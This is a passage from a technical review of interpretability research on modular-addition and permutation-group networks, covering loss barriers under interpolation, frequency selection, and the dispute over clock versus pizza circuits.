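A symmetry of the task shows that no ordering can remove the barrier, so the caution of Sharma and colleagues about failed searches does not apply here. Adding s to a, t to b and s+t to c turns every correct sum into another correct sum. Since cross-entropy is also convex, averaging the midpoint network's logits over all 113² such shifts can't raise the loss. The averaging deletes every wave that is not a function of a+b−c, including all the mixed terms, and leaves exactly (f_A+f_B)/8 without the unwanted waves inside f_A and f_B. So in the example no ordering brings the midpoint loss below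 2.32, at any width.

The assumption that the correct answer leads every wrong answer by the same amount is inaccurate for networks with few frequencies. It holds only if all 56 frequencies are present at equal strength, and two such networks would share every frequency. With five equal waves, as in the simplified version of Nanda and colleagues' main network, the correct answer leads the highest-scoring wrong answer by 2.41 and the average wrong answer by about 5.04. If two networks of this type share no frequency and each has a smallest lead of 10, the correct answer leads most wrong answers by much more than 10. A rough estimate that treats the wrong answers' scores as normally distributed then gives a midpoint loss of about 0.7 instead of 2.32, which is still a barrier because the loss at the endpoints is around 0.0001.

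Trained networks are even less regular. In one of Nanda and colleagues' runs, the wave with k = 44 was more than three times as strong as the one with k = 40. Their networks are also transformers with ReLU neurons, so the factor of 8 does not apply to them.

### Wide image classifiers that need no reordering

Researchers have measured the same combination of intact accuracy and shrunken logits in image classifiers. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, interpolated between independently trained networks without reordering their neurons at all. At normal width this failed, as expected. As the networks became wider, the accuracy of the midpoint network rose until it nearly matched that of the original two. The loss stayed too high, so they rescaled the midpoint's logits by a single constant, which they estimated on 20% of the test images, and computed the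 loss on the other 80%. These are the barriers they measured at the midpoint, with the rescaled loss in both cases:

| Network and images | Width multiplier | Accuracy barrier without / with reordering (percentage points) | Loss barrier without / with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.013 / −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 / 4.9 | 0.056 / 0.155 |
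| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 / 7.0 | 0.066 / 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 / 5.1 | 0.087 / 0.173 |

In three of the four rows, the average barrier was lower without reordering, though each average comes from only a few merges and the results vary considerably. Randomly reordering the neurons did not raise the barrier.

Ito and colleagues explain this with a rule for the output of a network with L layers. If λ is the share of network A, a very wide network on the line has logits close to

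$$\lambda^L f_A+(1-\lambda)^L f_B .$$

Midway between a pair of two-layer networks, the output is (f_A+f_B)/4. Gromov's network also has two layers, but its quadratic activation squares the factor of ½ from the incoming weights, so the output is (f_A+f_B)/8. In both cases, the midpoint network makes the same predictions as averaging the original networks' logits, but its own logits are smaller.

The reasons for the rule differ somewhat. It requires that the weights of one network give almost nothing when applied to the activity of the other, so that the two computations can run side by side in the averaged weights. In the wide image classifiers, most neurons were hardly active, and the active neurons of two networks mostly sat in different positions. In Gromov's network every neuron can be active in both, and the spread of phases makes the mixed terms cancel. Spare width is enough there too,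 because a neuron whose partner has zero weights also keeps exactly one eighth of its output. (Unused neurons also make barrier-free curved paths possible.)

The effect in the image classifiers depended on weight decay. Most of the experiments used a value of 0.003, and when Ito and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Weaker weight decay leaves more neurons in use, so the two networks' computations overlap and interfere. Nanda and colleagues also trained their modular-addition networks with strong weight decay, but the architecture is different enough that only measuring the barrier would show whether the rule applies.

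Ito and colleagues count two networks as linearly connected if the barrier vanishes after logit rescaling. Two sufficiently wide Gromov networks with different frequencies meet this definition, but under the ordinary one they have a loss barrier that no reordering of neurons removes. Anyone who uses barriers to detect mechanisms has to choose a definition beforehand. For this pair, the rescaled version gives the better answer, since both networks add numbers in the same way.

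### Is each frequency a separate basin?

A basin is a region of weights with low loss, surrounded by weights with higher loss. Under the single-basin hypothesis, which is equivalent to the permutation conjecture, all trained solutions lie in one basin once their neurons are suitably reordered. Neel Nanda argued in an informal comment that the hypothesis is clearly false for modular addition. He wrote that there is a solution for each of the 56 frequencies, and that a network that picks up cos(5x) has completely different weights from one that picks up cos(18x), so permuting the weights can't make them match. He left open that the hypothesis could be mostly true for other tasks.

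The calculation shows that no reordering makes the neurons of two such networks match, and that the distance between their weights is the same in every order. However, a large distance does not imply a loss barrier, and the barrier between networks with a single frequency can be small.

Suppose one network uses Gromov's weights with k = 5 and the other uses them with k = 18. With only one frequency, the right answer scores 0.15% higher than the next-best one, so a lead of 10 requires logits of about 6,500. Each network has 81 neurons, nine for each of the nine phase combinations used earlier. If the neurons are ordered so that every phase combination in one network is paired with every combination in the other exactly once, the mixed terms cancel exactly at every point on the line between the networks.

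At the midpoint both waves have shrunk to an eighth of their height, but the right answer now leads by about 46 because different wrong answers come close to it in each wave. An answer that almost ties with the right one at k = 5 is far behind at k = 18. The lead is smallest closer to the ends, at about 7.3, where the loss is 0.0013. The barrier between these two single-frequency solutions is therefore about 0.001, even without rescaling or any matching neurons.

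This example is artificial, because logits of 6,500 require large weights, which weight decay penalizes. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained used several frequencies each. For Gromov networks with several frequencies and none in common, the earlier calculation gives a real loss barrier under every ordering, so they are not linearly connected under the ordinary loss. If the networks are wide, this conclusion does not hold for accuracy or for the loss after logit rescaling. Whether the barrier refutes the permutation conjecture depends on whether training ever gives wide networks different frequencies.

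### One frequency turns into another by relabelling

The 56 single-frequency solutions have different weights, but any one can be turned into any other by multiplying every input and output by a suitable number modulo 113. This only renames the numbers in the task. For example, if the multiplier is 19, then a+b = c becomes 19a+19b = 19c, which is still a correct sum. A network that stored cos(2π·5a/113) for the input a now stores cos(2π·95a/113), which equals cos(2π·18a/113) because 95 = 113−18. The multiplier has therefore changed the frequency from k = 5 to k = 18.

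Relabelling rearranges the input and output columns of the weight matrices, while alignment rearranges the hidden neurons. Only alignment preserves the function. After relabelling, the network still gives the right answer to every sum, but different wrong answers come second. For k = 5 the closest competitors are 45 places away from the right answer, and for k = 18 they are 44 places away. (Permutation groups have relabellings of their own.)

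Relabelling explains less of the difference between networks with several frequencies. It multiplies all of a network's frequencies by the same number, so it usually can't turn one set of five into another. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. Relabelling sorts them into 68,211 families of 56 sets each, so two sets drawn at random have a 1 in 68,211 chance of belonging to the same family. Most pairs of five-frequency networks therefore differ by more than a relabelling, even though any single wave in one can be relabelled to match a wave in the other.

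Whether two such networks have the same mechanism depends on the definition, as it did for the two hand-built networks in *Git Re-Basin*. They share a mechanism if the term means only the algorithm, but not if it also includes the particular frequencies and phases the algorithm uses. Under the second definition, a loss barrier between them correctly indicates different mechanisms, but an experimenter can find that difference much more easily with a Fourier transform.

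### Which frequencies training selects

If training chose five of the 56 frequencies at random, with equal chances, 61.5% of pairs of networks would have none in common. Nanda and colleagues list the frequencies of five transformers that they trained in the same way, apart from the random seed, on addition mod 113:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
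| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Seven of the ten possible pairs share no frequency, and the other three share exactly one. This fits random selection well, which would give an average of 7.4 pairs without overlap for sets of these sizes. Five further runs on addition mod 109 also produced seven pairs without overlap, but one pair shared the frequencies 8, 32 and 41, which random selection would produce in only about one in 640 pairs of that size. With so few runs, this could be luck or a slight preference for certain frequencies.

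Two separately trained copies of this transformer, then, normally use different frequencies. An experimenter who finds a barrier between them should suspect this difference before suspecting a different algorithm. The number of frequencies also depends on the training method. Runs with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced networks with five to nine frequencies instead of the three to five in the table.

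Simpler networks behave differently when they are wide. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition mod 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies that exist for p = 23, with phases spread almost uniformly within each frequency.

They explain how a neuron comes to have one frequency. Its random starting weights are a mixture of waves of all frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the height of the incoming wave, β the height of the outgoing wave, and δ the amount by which their phases miss the relation that the solution needs. For squared neurons with small starting weights, training changes the heights approximately as

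$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos\delta .$$

Waves grow faster when they are already high and when δ is close to zero, and training also pushes δ towards zero. The frequency with the best starting combination of height and δ therefore soon outgrows all others in that neuron. If all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest δ comes to dominate, as He and colleagues prove. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide the outcome.

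During this early stage the neurons hardly influence one another. If each neuron settled on one of the 56 frequencies for p = 113 independently and with equal probability, only about 0.6% of networks with 512 neurons would miss any frequency. Gromov similarly reports that networks wider than (p−1)/2 neurons contain several copies of the waves with different phases. Two wide networks of this simple kind would therefore share all their frequencies and differ only in phase and neuron order, and alignment can remove most of those differences. The loss barrier between networks with different frequencies is a poor counterexample to the permutation conjecture because, in the simple network, it tends to disappear as the width grows.

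The layout used by He and colleagues makes alignment even easier because both inputs have the same incoming weights. φ and ψ are therefore equal, and each neuron has only one phase to match. However, with a shared phase, the waves in 2a−c and 2b−c no longer cancel. He and colleagues show that this produces spurious peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer.

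It is not clear why the transformer keeps so few frequencies with the same number of neurons. One possible reason is that its 512 neurons all read from a shared embedding of 128 numbers, so they can't learn their frequencies independently. Strong weight decay may also favour fewer frequencies. The proof by He and colleagues doesn't cover either explanation, because it applies only to an early stage of training on all input pairs, in a network without a shared trained embedding.

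Not every neuron has to end with one frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but less for the other 79. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) disproved the claim that training always drives an active neuron towards a single frequency.

The counterexample is a network with only one ReLU neuron, trained on all input pairs without weight decay. At the start, only the pair a = 0, b = 0 activates the neuron, and its outgoing weights favour wrong answers over the right one, 0. Training reduces the error by weakening the neuron's response until no input activates it, after which its weights stop changing. Apart from a constant, they consist of a single spike at the number 0, whose Fourier transform contains all frequencies equally. For p = 113, each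 frequency has 1/56 of the total, or 1.8%. An appendix, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, adds a case in which the neuron stays active and memorises a single sum.

Memana proves that such starting weights have a positive probability, but for p = 113 it must be tiny, because random weights would have to leave the neuron inactive on 12,768 of the 12,769 pairs. The proofs don't cover optimisers such as Adam, and a single neuron can't learn modular addition, so the result doesn't conflict with what He and colleagues observed in wide networks. It does affect how experimenters should compare frequencies before interpolating. They should not count a neuron that never responds as a difference between two circuits, because its weights can have any mixture of frequencies and it contributes nothing to the output.

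## Clock against pizza: two circuits for modular addition

Two clock networks with different frequencies use the same algorithm, so comparing them can only show whether a barrier appears without a difference in mechanism. Testing whether a difference in mechanism produces a barrier requires two networks that solve the same task with different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes what looks like such a pair. Some of the small transformers in the paper used the clock circuit, and others used a circuit named the pizza. Later papers dispute how different the two circuits are.

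### One sum in both circuits

Take p = 59, the modulus that Zhong and colleagues used, and the sum 10 + 20 = 30. With frequency k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6.1° (360°/59) apart on the circle. Both circuits start by placing 10 at 61.0° and 20 at 122.0°, which gives the coordinates (0.485, 0.875) and (−0.530, 0.848).

The clock circuit multiplies these coordinates. The cosine of the summed angle is 0.485 × (−0.530) − 0.875 × 0.848 = −0.999, and the sine, calculated in the same way, is −0.053. These are the coordinates of the point at 183.1°, where the number 30 lies. Each candidate c then gets the score cos(w(a+b−c)), where w = 2πk/p. The score is 1 for the answer 30 and 0.994 for 29 and 31.

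The pizza circuit averages the two points instead and gets (−0.023, 0.861). This point lies inside the circle, at 91.5°, which is half of 183.1°. Its distance from the centre is 0.862. In general,

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

where E_a and E_b are the two embedded points. All pairs with the same sum therefore average to points on one line through the centre. The lines for the 59 possible sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The hidden layer then doubles the angle and keeps the distance from the centre, and the score of c becomes

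$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

For 10+20 this is 0.862 for the answer 30 and 0.857 for its neighbours. Other pairs with the same sum get other scores:

| Pair | Clock score of 30 | Pizza score of 30 | Pizza's lead over 29 and 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.0057 |
| 10, 20 | 1 | 0.862 | 0.0049 |
| 5, 25 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.0027 |
| 0, 30 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.00015 |

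A network can double the angle without multiplying the inputs, because pairs of ReLU neurons can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues give a minimal pizza that uses this approximation once for each coordinate. On its own, the approximation is slightly too rough for p = 59 and k = 1. The resulting angle can be off by 3.2°, just over half the gap between neighbouring answers, so this minimal pizza would output 2 for every pair that adds up to 3.

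Trained networks use many more neurons. In one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons served a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained what such a group of neurons computes. A neuron with phase φ on the input side has a phase of almost exactly 2φ on the output side, and the phases of the group are spread roughly evenly. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral that doubles the angle exactly:

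$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the rectangles' total area differed from the integral by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. They trained 151 networks and examined the 100 in which every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In these, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

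### Where the pizza fails

The pair 0, 30 is difficult for the pizza circuit because its two points lie almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre. In exact arithmetic the correct answer still has the highest logit, because 59 is odd and so no two points are exactly opposite. But the margin is so small that a slight error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

With k = 1, the weakest differences a−b are 29 and 30. For another frequency k they are the differences d for which kd leaves a remainder of 29 or 30 when divided by 59. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, which they call Model A, had three main circles with k = 17, 3 and 44, and each has its own weak differences. This is the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| at these points, calculated for three ideal circles of equal strength:

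| Difference a−b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 57 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 or 49 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 or 33 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

No difference has a total below 0.90, because the circles never all fail at the same difference. Measurements on Model A show the same pattern. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy dropped to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain differences. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for Model B, a clock network that also kept three.

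Model A also had a second way to cover the weak differences. Each of its three circles came with an accompanying circle of twice the frequency. Two numbers that are opposite on the first circle lie close together on the second, because doubling turns a gap of 180° into one of 360°. The accompanying circle adds a score of

$$-\cos\!\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which favours the right answer most when w(a−b) is 180°, exactly where the main circle contributes nothing. By the end of training this hardly mattered in Model A, which kept an accuracy of 99.7% without the accompanying circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles form early and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

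In Yip and colleagues' networks, the doubled frequency mattered much more. They had expected logits of the pizza form, but that form fitted the logits of their main network less well (R² = 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the clock form did (R² = 0.98). When they counted only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza form fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85. The doubled frequency accounts for the discrepancy. If its wave is half as high as the main one, for example, the combined factor

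$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|-\tfrac12\cos\!\big(w(a-b)\big)$$

stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every difference, while the pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. A pizza circuit can therefore have logits that look much like a clock's. One possible reason for the contrast with Model A is weight decay, which Zhong and colleagues set to 2 and Yip and colleagues to 0.01.

### Constant and learned attention

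Model A and Model B differ in their attention heads. An attention head adds up information from the positions of a and b, and its attention weights determine how much each position counts. In Model B, as in a standard transformer, the attention weights depend on the inputs. The head multiplies these weights by other input-dependent quantities, which gives the network the products that a clock circuit needs. In Model A all attention weights are fixed at 1, so the heads can only add. Its hidden layer receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, which suits the pizza circuit.

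To study the cases in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α. They replaced the matrix M of attention weights in every head with

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J,$$

where J is a matrix of ones. The rate α = 1 gives Model B's architecture and α = 0 gives Model A's. They trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates, first at a fixed width of 128 (the length of the embedding vectors) and then at widths from 32 to 512. The hidden layer always had four times as many neurons as the width. Each run used 80% of the 3,481 pairs for training.

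Networks used the pizza circuit at low attention rates and the clock circuit at high rates. Zhong and colleagues describe the transition as sharp, with an almost straight boundary when attention rate is plotted against width. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to use the clock circuit. They suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

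The transition is not perfectly sharp. Zhong and colleagues infer from networks near the boundary that a network can hold both circuits, with some of its circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. A network can also switch from one circuit to the other during training. In a run with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

Zhong and colleagues compared only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Most of the other networks had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has explained their circuits.

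The sweep over α does not show how the loss changes between a pizza and a clock network, because each value of α defines a different architecture and Zhong and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for each one. A loss barrier lies between two trained networks of the same architecture. A sharp transition along α could therefore occur with a high barrier, a low one or none.

### Two diagnostics

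Zhong and colleagues needed an automatic way to tell whether a trained network was a clock or a pizza, so they defined two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit Q_abc of answer c reacts to small changes in the two embeddings:

$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

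Here S is a random set of 100 triples (a, b, c), and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A pizza circuit's output depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are equal and s_g is 1. In an ideal clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, looks only at the logits of right answers. It compares how much they vary among pairs with the same difference d and how much they vary overall:

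$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}\big(Q_{a,b,a+b}\ \text{with}\ b-a=d\big)}{\mathrm{std}\big(Q_{a,b,a+b}\ \text{over all}\ a,b\big)}.$$

In an ideal pizza the right answer's logit depends only on the difference, so the top of the fraction is 0. The two example networks had these values:

| | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.994 | 0.334 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

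According to Zhong and colleagues, distance irrelevance is typically between 0 and 0.4 for pizzas and between 0.4 and 1 for clocks. But to separate the two phases, they used cutoffs of 0.6 for distance irrelevance and 0.98 for gradient symmetricity, so a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 could count as either. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity disagree, they treat a low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for a pizza and a high gradient symmetricity as grounds for ruling out a clock.

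The formulas identify an ideal pizza more reliably than an ideal clock. In an ideal clock every right answer has the same logit, so distance irrelevance would be 0/0. It is defined for a trained clock network only because these logits vary a little, and Zhong and colleagues did not expect to find that they vary with a+b. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 0.334 is also well above the 0 of an ideal clock, so its circuit may not be a pure clock.

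### A pizza inside the clock's architecture

We can average a pizza network and a clock network only if both are points in the same weight space. A constant-attention network lacks the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, that a standard transformer uses to compute its attention weights, but a standard transformer can reproduce constant attention exactly. It computes scores of the form (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j), where x_i and x_j are the embeddings at two positions, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If W_Q and W_K are zero, all scores are zero and both positions get the weight ½. Yip and colleagues describe their own constant attention as attention with queries and keys held at zero.

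In Zhong and colleagues' version, constant attention has weights of 1 instead of ½, and the vector that enters the hidden layer is

$$y=x_b+\sum_j W_O^j W_V^j\,(x_a+x_b),$$

where the sum runs over the attention heads, and W_V and W_O are each head's value and output matrices. A standard transformer with zero scores gives the same formula with an extra factor of ½ before the sum. Doubling every W_V removes this factor. Every pizza network with constant attention therefore corresponds to a network with learned attention that computes exactly the same function, and a straight line can join it to a clock network of the same size.

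The result of such an interpolation depends on which weights are used to represent the pizza. Its attention scores are also zero if only W_Q is zero, whatever W_K is, so many points in the larger space represent the same pizza. If both matrices are zero in the pizza, W_Q and W_K at the midpoint are each half as large as in the clock, which reduces the clock's attention scores to a quarter. If the experimenter first copies the clock's W_K into the pizza, the scores fall only to a half. (Averaging the embeddings changes the scores further in both cases.) Neither choice affects the pizza's answers, but the two can give different barriers, and reordering the hidden neurons doesn't remove this difference.

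An experimenter could also avoid the problem by training both circuits in the same architecture. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza circuit with full learned attention by increasing the width to 1,024. The network had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the circuit.

### One algorithm or two?

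McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) first challenged the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, 10 is the only one that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

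Because 59 is prime, a network adding modulo 59 can't use smaller factors to narrow down the answer, but it can use waves to do so approximately. At frequency 17, a step of 7 moves a number by only 1/59 of a full turn, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. A neuron at this frequency that responds strongly to 30 therefore also responds to 23, 37 and other numbers a few steps of 7 away. These numbers form an approximate coset. A neuron at another frequency responds to a different group that also contains 30, so the right answer stands out when the network adds up the responses from several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies required for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p.

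They also found that simple networks use nearly all frequencies, but only a few when given a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. This supports the idea that the shared embedding limits how many frequencies transformers use.

Their claim is about a general template, which they compare to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They write that a network's features can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits". Their claim is therefore compatible with two mechanisms at the level of the weights, where interpolation takes place.

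Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the circuits differ even in their internal representations. They start from the observation that the input to most neurons in the first hidden layer has the form

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi).$$

They prove that a group of neurons with the same frequency then behaves in one of two ways. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group depends only on the sum of the two embedded points, and its inputs form the pizza's disc. If the two phases are independent, the group depends on all four coordinates of the two points, and its inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under these assumptions, the circle of summed angles that defines the clock cannot appear at this stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

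They tested this on hundreds of trained networks and on two that Zhong and colleagues had published, a clock and a pizza. In both published networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within a group of neurons with the same frequency, as the disc requires. The supposed clock's neurons also responded most strongly to input pairs with a close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the pizza. In the larger sample, the distributions of the inputs that activated neurons most strongly were similar for constant and learned attention, with a distance of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. Each was 0.17 to 0.20 away from the distribution for networks that receive the two embeddings side by side and form a torus.

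The appendices to the same paper contain the best grounds for keeping the two apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both of Zhong and colleagues' diagnostics, with gradient symmetricity now covering all triples instead of 100:

| Measure | Distance between constant and learned attention | Largest distance between any two architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |
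| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |

They describe the two kinds of transformer as very close under all measures, but they label the first gap a "very strong difference" in their table. Neither diagnostic classifies every network correctly. They also report that some neurons in networks with learned attention carry an additional wave in a+b, which must come from a multiplication before the hidden layer. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

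The trained networks thus seem to differ less than the two formulas do. The hidden layer does all the doubling of angles when attention is constant and most of it when attention is learned, in which case the attention heads also do some multiplication. Two papers from 2026 still use the original labels. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, although it also mentions the unified account. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes clocks, pizzas and a class of algorithms in between.

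### Do the two circuits have the same invariances?

Lubana and colleagues define mechanisms by invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's average loss the same. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a well-trained clock from a well-trained pizza, but replacing (a, b) with (a+t, b−t) does. This keeps the sum and changes the difference by 2t. All logits of an ideal clock stay the same, while those of an ideal pizza shrink or grow together. In the example, going from 10+20 to 0+30 divides the pizza's lead by 32.

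Under the literal definition, however, both circuits are invariant even to this change. The definition compares the original loss with the loss averaged over all possible values of the changed variable. Because 59 is odd, every combination of a sum and a difference belongs to exactly one pair. If the dataset contains all pairs, setting the difference to each possible value and averaging the results gives the average over all pairs, which is the original loss. A pizza's loss is higher at some differences and lower at others, but these variations cancel exactly in the average.

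To separate the circuits, an experimenter would have to measure the loss or the logits at each difference a−b, and the result would be a matter of degree. Model A would clearly fail such a test. Yip and colleagues' main network would nearly pass, because its doubled frequency makes its logits vary much less with a−b. Its neurons still carry out the pizza's steps, so a test on outputs can miss a difference in the circuit.

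### What barrier to expect

If the clock and the pizza are different mechanisms, there must be a loss barrier between networks that use them, or else the absence of a barrier doesn't imply a shared mechanism. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the two circuits are equivalent, a barrier that remains after aligning networks with the same frequencies would contradict Lubana and colleagues' conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues' account is compatible with either a barrier or none, because networks with very different weights can implement the same abstract algorithm.

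As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of the loss barrier between a clock and a pizza network. Zhong and colleagues cite Lubana and colleagues' paper, but they did not interpolate between trained networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* studies paths between networks trained on modular arithmetic, but its subject is the cause of grokking.

A calculation is possible for Gromov's network with squaring neurons, because its weights can hold both circuits. If the two incoming phases φ and ψ of its neurons are independent, it is a clock. If they are always equal, each neuron adds the two waves at the same phase before squaring, and the logits become proportional to

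$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is a pizza circuit whose factor is squared. The network in He et al., which has the same incoming weights for both inputs, is of this type.

Suppose that both networks have the same frequencies and many neurons for each. Pair every clock neuron with a pizza neuron whose single phase lies halfway between φ and ψ. The outgoing weights then match exactly, because the clock's outgoing phase is φ+ψ and the pizza's is twice its single phase. The incoming waves are at most 90° apart. Averaged over all neurons, the wave in a+b−c has these heights, relative to the clock:

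| w(a−b) | Clock | Midpoint | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The midpoint network is a weaker mixture of the two, with a height of 0.82 + 0.57 cos(w(a−b)). In an example with p = 113, all 56 frequencies have equal strength and the clock's right answer leads every wrong one by 10. The pizza's right answer also leads most wrong answers by 10, but it leads 2a and 2b by only 5. At the midpoint, the right answer leads most wrong answers by 8.2 and leads 2a and 2b by 5.3. The cross-entropy loss is 0.005 for the clock, 0.018 for the pizza and 0.040 for the midpoint, and the barrier along the whole line is about 0.03.

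In this idealised case, a clock and a pizza are almost linearly connected. If they count as different mechanisms, they are a counterexample to the claim that networks with no loss barrier between them share a mechanism. The calculation doesn't apply to Zhong and colleagues' transformers, which have ReLU neurons and attention heads.

Under the same assumption about leads, two wide clock networks with no frequency in common have a barrier of about 2.3, roughly eighty times as high. Anyone interpolating between a clock and a pizza transformer would therefore have to match their frequencies first. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and two networks that each pick three at random pick the same three in only 1 of 3,654 cases.

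## Representation circuits against coset circuits in permutation groups

The dispute over clocks and pizzas concerns networks with different kinds of attention. In a related dispute, two teams trained networks of the same kind to compose permutations, and each team found a different algorithm in the weights.

### Composing shuffles

There are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange five cards, counting the one that leaves every card in place. These permutations form the group S5. Applying permutation b and then a has the same effect as a single permutation, ab, which usually differs from ba. The network receives a and b as one-hot vectors and has to pick ab from the 120 permutations. There are 14,400 input pairs, and a network that gives all answers the same probability has a loss of ln 120, about 4.79.

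Both algorithms are easier to follow in S3, the six shuffles of three cards. A representation gives each shuffle x a matrix ρ(x) in such a way that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). To get one for S3, put the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Shifting all cards one place along is then a rotation r by 120°, and swapping two cards is a reflection s:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad \rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad \rho(r)\rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

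The product is the reflection that represents rs. We can identify it by multiplying it by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The right candidate gives the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. The other two reflections give a trace of −1, and the three rotations (counting the identity) give 0.

Coset circuits use less information about each shuffle. The two shuffles in S3 that keep the card in place 3 where it is form a subgroup, a set closed under composition. Its left cosets sort the six shuffles by where they move the card in place 3, and its right cosets sort them by which card ends up in place 3. Suppose b moves the card in place 3 to place 1, and a moves the card in place 1 to place 2. Then ab moves the card in place 3 to place 2, whatever a and b do with the other cards. A few such facts are enough to identify ab.

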